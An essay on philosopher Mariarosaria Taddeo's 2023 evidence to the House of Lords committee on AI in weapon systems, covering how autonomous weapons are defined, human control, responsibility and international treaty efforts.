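# Mariarosaria Taddeo's evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems

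## The inquiry, the hearing and the witness

The House of Lords Select Committee on AI in Weapon Systems, a temporary committee of the upper house of the UK Parliament, spent most of 2023 examining how Britain should develop and use weapons that rely on artificial intelligence. It published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave oral evidence on 27 April 2023. She told the committee that states had defined these weapons cynically, and that AI behaves so unpredictably that it is very hard to hold a person responsible for what it does. Taddeo also sat on the expert panel that advises the Ministry of Defence (MOD) on AI ethics, and said that putting the MOD's ethical principles into practice would take a body with more power than that panel had.

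An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action, though states and experts dispute the exact definition. Someone who fires a guided missile at a particular tank has chosen the target, but someone who switches on an AWS may have chosen only an area, a period and a type of target, leaving the system to select the specific targets.

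International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. It applies to AWS as to any other weapon, and much of the argument before the committee was about whether it is enough. Those who think it is insufficient usually want new law to require meaningful human control, which means that people understand a weapon well enough, and keep enough power over it, to direct its use of force and answer for it. The MOD prefers the term "context-appropriate human involvement", meaning human judgement exercised across a system's life, in ways and at times that depend on how the system is used.

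### The committee

A Lords select committee can call witnesses, collect documents and make recommendations, but it cannot make law, and ministers can reject its recommendations. Commons committees mostly shadow government departments, as UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains, while Lords committees take up specialist subjects. The Lords also appoint special inquiry committees, which investigate one current issue and finish within a year. The Government has committed to responding to a committee's report within two months where possible, so a committee can expect ministers to explain any disagreement publicly.

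For 2023, peers proposed 20 of these inquiries, and the House of Lords Liaison Committee, which allocates resources for committee work, chose four. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed the one on weapons, and the committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) gives the background. In June 2022 the MOD had published a Defence AI Strategy, which counted more than 200 AI research and development programmes and made clear that the MOD meant to use AI in weapons as well as in offices. A companion policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, promised context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify and attack targets. Critics such as the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign objected that it did not explain how anyone would decide what was appropriate. A United Nations group of government experts had discussed AWS since 2017 without agreeing on a definition or binding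 rules. The Liaison Committee suggested that an inquiry might ask whether the MOD's policy was a sufficient ethical safeguard and whether existing IHL could regulate these weapons.

The Lords appointed the committee on 31 January 2023, with thirteen members and Lord Lisvane in the chair. The motion, which Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 31st January 2023* (2023) reproduces from Hansard, allowed it to send for "persons, papers and records" and required it to report by the end of November. The committee asked experts and non-experts to submit written evidence by 10 April. It already described the Government's policy on AWS as "somewhat sparse" in that appeal, which PoliticsHome published as *We are calling for evidence*.

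The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that had sent in one of the submissions. The group welcomed much of the committee's report but complained that the members came entirely from the political and military establishment, and that some of them at times struggled with the technology. The complaint about membership has some merit, since Lord Browne of Ladyton had been Defence Secretary and Lord Houghton of Richmond was a professional soldier. The members' backgrounds probably help to explain why the questions on 27 April returned so often to what ships and soldiers already do.

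### The hearing

Taddeo appeared at the committee's fourth evidence session, which was held in public on a Thursday morning. Thirteen peers attended. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) numbers the questions from 43 to 63. Despite the title, neither the members nor the witnesses have had a chance to correct the transcript, according to a note on its first page, so some odd phrases may not be the speaker's own.

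Taddeo appeared with two other witnesses. Alexander Blanchard, a political theorist, was a digital ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. Verity Coyle was a senior campaigner and adviser at Amnesty International, which belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. After the witnesses briefly introduced themselves, Lord Lisvane asked why AI in a weapon calls for extra scrutiny. The peers went on to ask about hacking, intelligence analysis, self-defence, the prospects for a treaty, the MOD's ethics panel and, as time ran short, the Government's White Paper on AI regulation.

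Coyle wanted a treaty that would oblige states to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, and would ban systems that cannot be used with such control and systems that target people. Lord Hamilton of Epsom raised the case of Phalanx, a gun on Royal Navy ships that can fire at incoming missiles and aircraft without human intervention, and pointed out that an attacking aircraft has a human being in it. Coyle first said that she would ban the system if it was targeting humans. She later withdrew that answer and said the treaty would regulate Phalanx rather than ban it, because it works within fixed limits of time and space, people can switch it off, and it does not learn. The correction makes her position more workable, but leaves unclear how the ban on targeting people would apply when the target is an aircraft with a pilot.

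Taddeo proposed no ban of that kind. "I am not dogmatically against these weapons," she said, adding that she was open to conditions and compromises so long as everyone understood that the risks were concrete. She thought the seriousness of those risks depended on the setting. Blanchard, who had worked with her on the ethics of AI in intelligence analysis, held similar views and had prepared similar comments for the opening question. Coyle wanted new law, while Blanchard talked mostly about adapting existing checks, such as the legal review of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

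All three wanted some form of regulation, but several peers doubted that it would achieve much. Lord Fairfax of Cameron mentioned the allegations of tens of thousands of war crimes in Ukraine and wondered whether anyone would ever successfully prosecute them. Taddeo replied that routine breaches of IHL do not lead people to question its validity, and that people can hope to hold offenders to account only because the law exists. Lord Lisvane then contrasted AWS with nuclear weapons, saying that inspectors can find the heavy industry needed to make plutonium, whereas someone could build an autonomous weapon in a suburban shed. Taddeo doubted that a weapon from a shed could rival a state's. She also said that she came from a place with many burglaries, where burglars were very hard to catch, but people still locked their doors.

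That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a law is pointless unless it is always enforceable. It is a weaker reply to Lord Sarfraz, who asked what happens if Britain regulates itself and its adversaries "do not play ball", because a treaty, unlike a lock, first restrains those who adopt it. Taddeo answered that states can create incentives for others to join, and that those who disregard human rights should not set the standard for everybody else. Blanchard questioned the premise and could see no military advantage in a weapon that cannot tell combatants from non-combatants. This seems right for such weapons, but an adversary who ignored the rules might well gain something from a weapon that discriminates well enough and reacts faster than any human, but leaves nobody clearly responsible when it errs.

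### Taddeo's posts and her declared interest

Taddeo described herself to the committee as a philosopher who had worked for 20 years on the ethics of digital technologies and how it should inform governance. Conflict had been part of that work for most of that time. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Mariarosaria Taddeo*, she held fellowships in information warfare at the University of Hertfordshire and in cybersecurity and ethics at Warwick before she moved to Oxford. She became an associate professor there in January 2020. Oxford gave her the title of Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies in September 2023, some months after the hearing.

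She also had two ties to the MOD. Its research laboratory, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), funded her ethics fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Turing appoints Dstl Ethics Fellow Mariarosaria Taddeo* (2020) announced the appointment in May 2020, along with a two-year research project she would lead, but her profile dates the fellowship from 2021 to 2025. Since 2021 she had also sat on the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of outside and internal experts with no decision-making power. She attended its meeting on 19 April 2023, eight days before the Lords hearing, as the AI Ethics Advisory Panel's *Readout and Actions* (2023) records. She was still attending in December 2025, when, according to the AI Ethics Advisory Panel's *Minutes* (2025), Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute was guest speaker.

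Lord Browne asked how people came to be on the panel, and whether it included academics whose research the MOD or the Government had funded. Taddeo said that she had taken no part in choosing the members, and that she had a "clear, but not secret, conflict of interest" because Dstl paid for part of her research. Blanchard's job title included Dstl's name, but nobody asked him about it.

The interest does little to weaken her criticisms of the MOD. Someone who takes the department's money has no obvious reason to ask for a board that could veto its operations, as she went on to do. Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) drew the same inference and stressed that these concerns came from someone close to the MOD, not from campaigners. Her favourable remarks about the MOD call for more caution. She said that it had set up the panel in good faith and had taken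 its feedback very seriously, but the committee had little besides her word for this because the panel's discussions were not public.

Drone Wars UK seems to have misread one of Taddeo's remarks. She said that "this discussion" lasted an hour and a half and that, with many experts in the room, "we did not even scratch the surface". The group took this as a complaint about the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, but she was more likely talking about the Lords hearing and arguing that a subject this large needs standing panels. The Lords had scheduled their hearing from 10 to about 11.30, while the panel had scheduled two hours for its meeting the week before.

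Taddeo had also spoken about autonomous weapons in Parliament seven months earlier, before the select committee existed, and the two occasions are easy to confuse. On 7 September 2022 she and Coyle were among six speakers at a meeting of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of members of both houses. The group met in a Lords committee room, with Lord Clement-Jones as one of its two chairs, and Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022) records what the speakers said. No written submission from Taddeo to the select committee has come to light, so her evidence to its inquiry appears to consist only of what she said on 27 April 2023.

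### After the hearing

The committee reported seven months later. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a plain-language summary of the report, highlights four proposals. The Government should work for a swift international agreement on lethal AWS and lead efforts to prohibit AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. It should also adopt an operational definition of AWS and ensure human control at every stage of a system's life.

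Ministers replied on 21 February 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Building a smarter smartbomb*, 2024), nearly three weeks after the usual two-month deadline. In the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), they agreed that nobody can transfer accountability for the use of weapons to a machine, but declined to adopt a definition.

The Lords debated the report and the reply on 19 April 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024) has the text. Lord Lisvane gave the Government "two cheers". Lord Houghton complained, without naming anyone, that some of the expert witnesses seemed to earn their living by making an ethical puzzle out of a practical problem of battlefield management. Lord Browne thought that ministers and officials would do well to study the experts' testimony. He also put to the minister Taddeo's argument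 that, without a definition, unscrupulous states can develop autonomous weapons without ever calling them that.

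## Defining autonomous weapons

The argument that Lord Browne later put to the minister came out of the exchange about Phalanx. Taddeo told the peers that the exchange raised a question of definition she had been meaning to discuss. In her answer to question 45 in the House of Lords transcript, she began by noting that states have no agreed definition of an AWS. Individual states had offered definitions, but she thought they had done so "cynically", with "almost sci-fi requirements". Such demanding requirements let people design, develop and test a weapon that picks its own targets without having to call it autonomous.

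Taddeo then said that a better definition should capture the new weapons' ability to learn and adapt, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. She considered this ability the source of the concern about them. Autonomy alone cannot explain that concern, because armed forces have long had automatic weapons such as landmines. She concluded that states should seek a realistic, scientifically grounded definition that they could all accept, and could then begin to consider how to regulate the weapons.

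Someone could agree with Taddeo that states have set the threshold for autonomy too high without thinking that learning belongs in the definition. The committee reached roughly this position.

### The British wording

Britain's definition is one of the best examples of a high bar, though Taddeo did not mention it in that answer. In 2018 an MOD publication on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In 2016 British diplomats had told a UN meeting that a fully autonomous weapon would have to understand what a commander intended to do and, perhaps more importantly, why. Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, contrasted the British wording with the much broader American definition. Since 2012 the US Government has classed a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after someone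 activates it.

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve definitions from states and international organisations. Several had the same fault as the British one. France described lethal AWS as future systems that "do not currently exist". China's definition required, among other things, that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it would kill regardless of conditions or targets. It seems unlikely that any army would order such a weapon. Britain's statement that it had no plans to acquire weapons that fitted its own definition did not limit what it could acquire, because no such weapons existed.

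The two philosophers also thought that AI was very unlikely ever to gain the understanding that the British definition required. That was more plausible in 2022 than it is now, when AI agents carry out long tasks from a brief statement of what somebody wants. If this counts as understanding intent, the old British standard is now achievable, but it would still exclude every simpler weapon that chooses its own targets.

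In 2018 an earlier Lords committee, on AI in general, urged the Government to bring its definition into line with everyone else's and warned of a "semantic haze", as Airforce Technology reported. Britain later adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system without withdrawing its own. NATO's definition covers any system that decides and acts to accomplish "desired goals" within defined parameters. Taddeo and Blanchard found this too generic to be useful because it doesn't specify whether the goals are political, strategic or the machine's own.

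It is harder to establish whether the drafters were cynical. The 2022 article quotes UN researchers who expected both opponents and proponents of these weapons to choose definitions that suited them. But Taddeo's argument does not depend on the drafters' motives, because a definition that set the bar too high by mistake would exclude the same weapons.

### Is learning essential?

Taddeo and Blanchard's proposed definition relies on a distinction from computer science between automatic devices, which only react to a trigger, and autonomous agents, which can change their own internal states without another agent directly intervening. In a neural network, for example, the internal state is the arrangement of its nodes and the values of its weights. Transition rules govern how an agent moves from one state to the next, and an agent that can change these rules can learn.

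They define an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to reach a goal in a changing environment. It "may also be endowed with some abilities for changing its own transition rules". It is deployed to use physical force against a person or an object, and it can "identify, select or attack" the target on its own. The definition covers weapons with or without human supervision, because it treats control as a way of using the weapon and not as something that stops it being autonomous. A lethal AWS is one whose goal is to use force against human beings.

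Learning is therefore optional, and the article says that both rule-based and learning systems qualify. Yet its abstract lists the capacity to adapt among the essential factors, and the authors criticise the American definition and that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which they consider the two most comprehensive, for leaving it out. The most likely explanation is that they regard adaptability as a scale on which a weapon can score zero, and want the definition to mention the scale so that people ask where a given weapon sits. This position is coherent, and more careful than what Taddeo said at the hearing, where a listener could easily have concluded that a weapon that does not learn is not really the kind of weapon at issue.

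If Taddeo's definition had required a weapon to be able to learn, it would have defeated her purpose, because every extra condition excludes more weapons. A state whose drone hunted for tanks by fixed rules could then truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons. The twelve official definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard examined support this, since only the French and Chinese ones mention learning, and those are two of the narrowest.

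### The committee's definition and three weapons

The committee concluded that without an operational definition Britain could not easily make meaningful policy on autonomous weapon systems or take a full part in international discussions. It saw no good reason why Britain could not follow others who had adopted "flexible, technology-agnostic definitions" (recommendation 4). In recommendation 5 it gave two definitions, which the Ministry of Defence reprinted in its reply. A "fully" autonomous system is one that, after someone switches it on, needs nothing more from its operator to "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force". A "partially" autonomous system has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in critical functions, such as classifying or intercepting a target.

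The first of these definitions is close to the American wording of 2012, and neither mentions learning. The weapons discussed at the hearing show the effect of this omission most clearly.

Phalanx is fully autonomous by the committee's definition, since it needs no operator once the crew have switched it on. It also meets the definition's reference to "lethal force", because it can shoot down piloted aircraft as well as missiles. It meets the 2022 definition too. Taddeo and Blanchard's example of a weapon that works without adapting is a sensor that detects an incoming object and an algorithm that fires to destroy it, which is roughly how Phalanx works. But Phalanx does not learn, as Coyle pointed out, so it lacks the feature that Taddeo had said made AWS so problematic. Taddeo seemed comfortable with that result. When Lord Houghton later described a ship defending itself in this way, she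 agreed that the risks were real but improbable, because the conditions are so controlled.

Taddeo and Blanchard do not count a landmine as an AWS, because it pursues no goal and simply goes off when somebody steps on it. The committee's wording is less clear. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the committee's first evidence session on 23 March that a mine fits the ICRC's definition "as a very rudimentary autonomous weapon system" (House of Lords, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023), and that definition closely resembles the committee's. The word "identify" in the committee's definition probably excludes a mine that will explode under either a soldier or a cow, but it might not exclude one whose sensors set it off only for a particular type of vehicle.

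The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is the hardest of the three to classify. Coyle said that its operators can turn its autonomous functions on and off. According to Blanchard, a UN report had identified it as the first AWS to be used, but it was not clear whether it had been operating autonomously. He added that manufacturers tend to advertise a weapon as fully autonomous because that helps to sell it, then revise the specification once it attracts publicity. Under the 2022 definition, the Kargu-2 is an AWS even with a person in control, because that definition depends on what a weapon can do. Under the committee's definition, it is fully autonomous with its autonomous functions on, and perhaps only partially autonomous with them off. Nobody told the committee whether the drone learns, which would be even harder for an outsider to discover than which mode it was in. When Taddeo discussed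 weapons already in use, she said that what made the difference was whether they had operated with full autonomy or with a human in the loop, and she did not mention learning.

The committee accepted her call for a definition and for a lower bar, but left out the feature she had stressed most. Later evidence suggests that it was right to do so. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who works with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the session of 29 June that even very simple autonomy causes problems. In her example, which she had heard from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a navy pilot on an exercise tried to fire a dummy missile. A simple automatic system on the aircraft detected that something was blocking the firing tube and selected another, and the pilot fired a live missile. The system had learned nothing and had worked as designed, but it could not tell an exercise from combat.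 A definition that depended on the term "artificial intelligence" would also date quickly. Nolan said in the same session that the term's boundaries had shifted a great deal even during her own career (House of Lords, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023).

### Objections to having a definition at all

Noam Lubell, a professor of law at the University of Essex, doubted that anyone should rush to define AWS and gave the committee four reasons on 23 March. Almost any definition will include weapons that have existed for decades, such as the radar-homing missiles of the 1980s. Definitions also focus too much on autonomy when AI is the real concern, a view Taddeo shares. Autonomy belongs to particular functions, so calling a whole system autonomous can be misleading. Finally, the technology changes so fast that new systems would soon fall outside any fixed definition. Lubell preferred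 to clarify the rules of IHL, including how much human supervision they require, and apply them to every weapon regardless of its label.

Some of these objections are weaker than they seem. Hinds accepted a definition that covers existing weapons, because the ICRC uses a broad definition to identify weapons that need some kind of rules and a narrower category within it to identify those that states should ban. The committee's "partially" autonomous class roughly addresses the point about functions. On the pace of change, Naval Technology reported that Lord Lisvane thought the committee's wording robust but accepted that states would need to agree on how to amend it if something wholly unforeseen appeared. When the Bishop of Coventry pressed him, Lubell conceded that a new treaty on a particular category of weapons would have to define them. His objection therefore applies mainly to proposals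 to clarify existing law, and is no reason to leave a definition out of a new treaty.

At the same session, Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London made a criticism that is harder to answer. AI might identify a target from intelligence data and pass it to an ordinary fighter jet. The jet is not an autonomous weapon and the software is not obviously a weapon, so a definition of AWS could miss the combination. The committee's wording does not clearly cover this case, and neither does Taddeo and Blanchard's, unless one reads the "or" in "identify, select or attack" very generously.

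Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge who also works with the campaign, questioned Taddeo's order of events. Yusef said on 29 June that treaty negotiations almost never begin with definitions, and that states reach them by bargaining. If states had to agree on definitions first, few would ever start negotiating. This seems right, and it weakens the last step of Taddeo's argument, because states need a definition by the time they sign a treaty but can begin work without one.

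The Government objected on political grounds. In its reply of February 2024 the Ministry of Defence granted that definitions can help policymaking but said it did not intend to adopt one "at this time". It feared that campaigners and other states would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. It also complained that the committee's wording was based only on what a system could do, whatever controls people had placed on it, so the argument might extend even to a weapon prevented from acting autonomously. The Kargu-2 shows that this worry has some substance, but it also shows why outsiders care about capability, since they can seldom check how anyone has used the weapon.

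The fear that adopting a definition would lead to a ban looks exaggerated. The United States has had an official definition since 2012 and was still free to oppose a binding treaty in 2026. Britain had also taken the same risk before. Enemark told the committee that the UK had put its name to draft articles at the UN whose opening statement described AWS in similar language to that used by the Americans and the ICRC.

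### Lord Browne and the minister

In the Lords debate of 19 April 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, Lord Browne (2024) devoted his speech to the lack of a definition of autonomous weapon systems (AWS). The MOD had explained that terms such as AWS "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". Lord Browne compared making policy on that basis to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret and whose existence is only a rumour. He quoted Taddeo's call for a definition that is "realistic" and "technologically and scientifically grounded", and asked the minister to reconsider.

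Lord Browne changed Taddeo's argument slightly when he repeated it. In the transcript, she accuses "different state actors" of cynicism without exempting Britain, and the 2022 article had singled out the British wording for criticism. Lord Browne said instead that "unscrupulous states" exploited the confusion. He also presented her appeal as addressed to the British Government, though she had asked for agreement in international forums. His changes made the point easier for a minister to accept, but they removed the suggestion that the minister's own department had been part of the problem.

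The minister, the Earl of Minto (2024), rejected the call for a definition in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, replying that IHL already governs these systems, so defining them "will not strengthen their lawful use". He said that states that flout the law could use a definition to hold back the research of those that respect it. He did not answer Lord Browne's main question of how Parliament can judge a policy on weapons that the Government will not describe. A little later, Minto assured the House that Britain does not possess fully autonomous weapons systems and has no intention of developing them. That would be wrong under the committee's definition, because the Royal Navy has Phalanx, and true under the old British definition, though it would then rule out very little. Without an official definition, nobody can tell which weapons he meant, which illustrates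 the problem Taddeo had complained about a year earlier.

Minto's speech appears to be the last full ministerial statement on the question. Labour replaced the Conservatives in government that July, but no official British definition of AWS is known to have appeared since.

### The case for international rules

Taddeo told the sceptics that breaches do not void a law and that adversaries should not set the standard. Both replies rested on her view, which she explained to Lord Fairfax, that the laws of war are commitments to other states and also a state's promise to its own citizens not to fight dishonourably. That promise has some value even if an enemy does not make it, so it partly answers Lord Sarfraz's fear of being left behind. But it does not obviously call for a treaty, since Parliament could write the same promise into British law, and ministers would say that the MOD's ethical principles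 already contain it. Her better argument for a treaty was the one she gave Lord Lisvane, when she asked what anyone could do on catching people with a weapon that no rule had made illegal.

Recommendation 25 went further than Taddeo, who had spoken of conditions and compromises and set no timetable. It called for "a swift agreement of an effective international instrument on lethal AWS", with Britain in the lead. Under the recommendation, states would agree on what makes a system compliant with international humanitarian law, keep human moral agency at the centre, and prohibit systems that did not meet these requirements. The committee did not think this should wait for an internationally agreed definition, and it wanted Britain to adopt the committee's own definition immediately.

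The Ministry of Defence answered that IHL was already an effective framework and that the right place for discussion was the group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Britain had just joined the other parties in telling that group to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind it would be. In the April debate, Minto called the swift agreement the committee wanted "a gift to our adversaries".

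Progress has been slow. In 2024 the Netherlands, which chaired the expert group, began circulating a "rolling text" of possible elements, which it revised between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states supported using the group's work in this way, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

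The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, had to make the decision. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing IHL was enough. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

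The parties settled for giving the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement "watered-down". That description is probably fair, although the new mandate is for an instrument, while the 2023 mandate was only for elements of one.

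Coyle's account of the obstacle has held up better than Taddeo's. Coyle told the peers in 2023 that the consensus rule let any state block progress in this forum, that Russia was doing so, and that other states were sheltering behind it. Taddeo blamed a polarised debate and the lack of a definition. The debate is still polarised, but the states that stopped a treaty mandate in Geneva objected to binding rules as such, and the United States did so even though it had a usable definition of its own.

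## Unpredictability, human control and responsibility

Taddeo wanted a definition to mention learning because she thought learning made these weapons hard to predict, and she based most of her case against them on that unpredictability. Lord Lisvane opened the hearing by asking what sets AI in weapons apart. In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee transcript, she answered that AI is "a form of agency" that can act on its surroundings and learn from the result. She saw three problems with using it for force: nobody can fully predict what it will do, it is very hard to hold anyone responsible for the outcome, and its mistakes reach much further than a person's.

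The peers did not ask how far a mistake could spread. A soldier who mistakes a shovel for a rifle endangers whoever that soldier meets, but if an army installs one faulty model in a thousand drones, all of them may make the same mistake. Taddeo's own example was bias, which could lead a system to pick out targets for the wrong reasons. She did not mention that using the same model in every drone also has an advantage. Engineers who find the fault can correct it in all of them, which nobody can do with soldiers, so the danger is greatest before anyone notices the fault.

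### Can better knowledge make the weapons predictable?

Taddeo gave several reasons why AI is hard to predict. Some models are less predictable than others, though she thought none was fully predictable. Something unforeseen in the setting may trigger new, unwanted behaviour. Adversaries can also manipulate a system. In image recognition, for example, pixel changes that no person would notice can make a system misidentify an object with great confidence. Blanchard added that several AI systems working together may interact in ways that are hard to understand.

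Lord Lisvane asked whether this caution came from ignorance and would become unnecessary with better knowledge. Taddeo replied that, "quite the contrary", experts were cautious because they knew the technology's limits well, and that those limits were "intrinsic to the technology itself".

Taddeo was right if predicting a weapon means foreseeing everything it will do. An engineer could understand a tunnel-mapping drone perfectly and still not know where it will go, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. The committee similarly concluded that testing an autonomous weapon system against every scenario "may be impossible" (conclusion 8).

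But a commander seldom needs to foresee everything a weapon will do. It may be enough to know that it will stay inside a given area and attack only ships, and better knowledge of the weapon helps with that. An armed force can choose a model whose workings people can inspect, and can stop it learning once it has passed its tests. In a 2022 article on moral responsibility, Taddeo and Blanchard advised armed forces to buy interpretable systems and to work on making them more predictable, which assumes that knowledge makes a difference. Taddeo's answer to Lord Lisvane was therefore too strong. Some unpredictability will always remain, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

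### Tracing an outcome to an intention

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Taddeo argued that AI creates such a gap because responsibility requires tracing an outcome back to what somebody intended. If a weapon does something nobody predicted, its designer, developer and user did not intend it. Looking further back does not help much, because AI is the work of many scattered engineers, and the people involved change over time. Each may have done something harmless that contributed to a terrible result. She mentioned the Nuremberg trials, where the tribunal insisted on punishing individuals because "abstract entities" do not commit crimes.

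Taddeo's argument is weak on intention. People blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian, even though the driver didn't mean to, because the driver knowingly took the risk. An officer who releases an unpredictable weapon into a crowded street seems to be in much the same position. Taddeo and Blanchard answered in 2022 that negligence covers what somebody could and should have prevented, whereas a learning weapon can work correctly and still do something nobody could have anticipated. That is a good defence for an officer who had sound reasons to think the weapon safe, but a poor one for an officer who knew it was unpredictable in that setting. The responsibility gap therefore covers fewer cases than Taddeo suggested.

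On 6 July 2026, a group of Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, beyond the control of their operators. According to Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), their developers had trained them to target fuel canisters, which someone had identified near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets likely amounts to a war crime. If so, the people who chose that category of target and launched the drones are responsible, and investigators don't have to explain why one drone went astray to establish that.

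The other incident is closer to what Taddeo feared when she told Lord Houghton that sabotage of AI could produce "a very unwanted outcome and no culprit". On 7 May two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, and Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports a theory the Latvian military has discussed, that the drones locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. On that theory, the Ukrainians hit the Latvian facility by accident, and the Russians may only have been trying to protect themselves.

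Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend the use of lethal autonomous weapons and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. If such a weapon exposed civilians to far less danger than soldiers would, a civilian might reasonably prefer it, even if nobody could be held responsible for the deaths it still caused. Taddeo and Blanchard hold that even an enemy is owed someone who accepts responsibility for killing him. The civilian's preference seems to matter more, but only if somebody has shown that the danger is lower, which is hard to do for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

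### The moral gambit

The year before she gave evidence, Taddeo and Blanchard had proposed a solution: the people who design, develop or use an AWS should accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does, including what nobody can foresee. She did not tell the peers about it. Taddeo and Blanchard called it a "moral gambit" because these people hope that nothing goes wrong but agree to take the blame if it does. Accepting this responsibility has to be voluntary. They rejected the simpler idea that a senior officer is responsible simply because of their post, since that responsibility would be nominal and the officer might become a scapegoat.

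They allowed the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. Anyone who took it with a lethal AWS would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack. Soldiers may lose that immunity, but even they can expect that an enemy who kills them does so on purpose and not because a gamble failed. They concluded that deploying lethal AWS is morally unacceptable.

That is much stricter than Taddeo's evidence to the Lords, in which she said she was not dogmatically against "these weapons" and was open to compromise. The two statements are compatible if she was also thinking of non-lethal weapons. Still, it might have helped the committee to know that she had already ruled out the lethal ones in print.

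The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is also less clear than it looks, because Taddeo and Blanchard draw it by the weapon's purpose. A weapon meant to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal, so the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia would qualify. Taddeo and Blanchard would presumably still forbid that attack, since they require strong assurance that the risk of unintended deaths is as low as possible. Their test works badly for a crewed submarine or a tank, where destroying the equipment usually means killing the people inside.

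Making responsibility voluntary raises a further problem, because a drunk driver or a reckless officer deserves blame without having agreed to it beforehand. Accepting responsibility may also have few consequences. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake but punished nobody, although people had chosen the target. An officer would have an even stronger excuse if the weapon had selected the target.

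### An override, sparring and a monitored copy

Taddeo proposed specific controls at the hearing, several of them in reply to Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, who had asked how to protect these weapons from interference and malfunction. Taddeo did not use the phrase "meaningful human control" in her answers, though Coyle and Lord Houghton both did.

When Baroness Hodgson asked about neutralising a weapon that someone had taken over, Taddeo said that a human override and a kill switch were essential. This is simple on a ship's gun, since the crew are beside it, but harder on a drone. One reason to make a drone autonomous is that the enemy can jam its radio link, and the same jamming would block an order to stop. A drone made autonomous for that reason needs limits that work without a link, such as shutting down after a set time.

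She also recommended adversarial training, in which AI systems attack each other and adapt to the attacks they face. Regulators could require a certain amount of it before certifying a weapon as robust. It should help against attacks that resemble the ones in training, but it cannot cover every attack because, as she and Blanchard had written, there are far too many possible manipulations to test.

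Taddeo's most unusual suggestion was to run a copy of the fielded system under controlled conditions. An attacker may change a weapon's behaviour just enough to benefit, but too little for its users to notice in time. If the fielded system differed too much from the copy, an alarm would warn the users. Baroness Doocey at first took this to mean sending a second weapon to check on the first. Taddeo explained that the copy would stay in a test environment, where engineers could see what each of its many parameters should be. Baroness Doocey replied that she understood but was not sure she agreed.

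Baroness Doocey did not give her reasons, but there are good ones. A weapon that learns in the field should differ from an undeployed copy even if nobody has tampered with it, so the comparison might produce constant false alarms. If the fault was there before deployment, both systems will share it and the comparison won't reveal it. Taddeo conceded that nobody can intervene after launch with some weapons, so a warning could only help the next time. The method looks more useful for a system on a long patrol than for a missile.

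Years of reading American defence reports had convinced Lord Browne that nobody can protect a system connected to the internet, so he asked whether AI weapons should be disconnected. Taddeo later said that a connection lets a system learn and adapt, and that whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on the setting.

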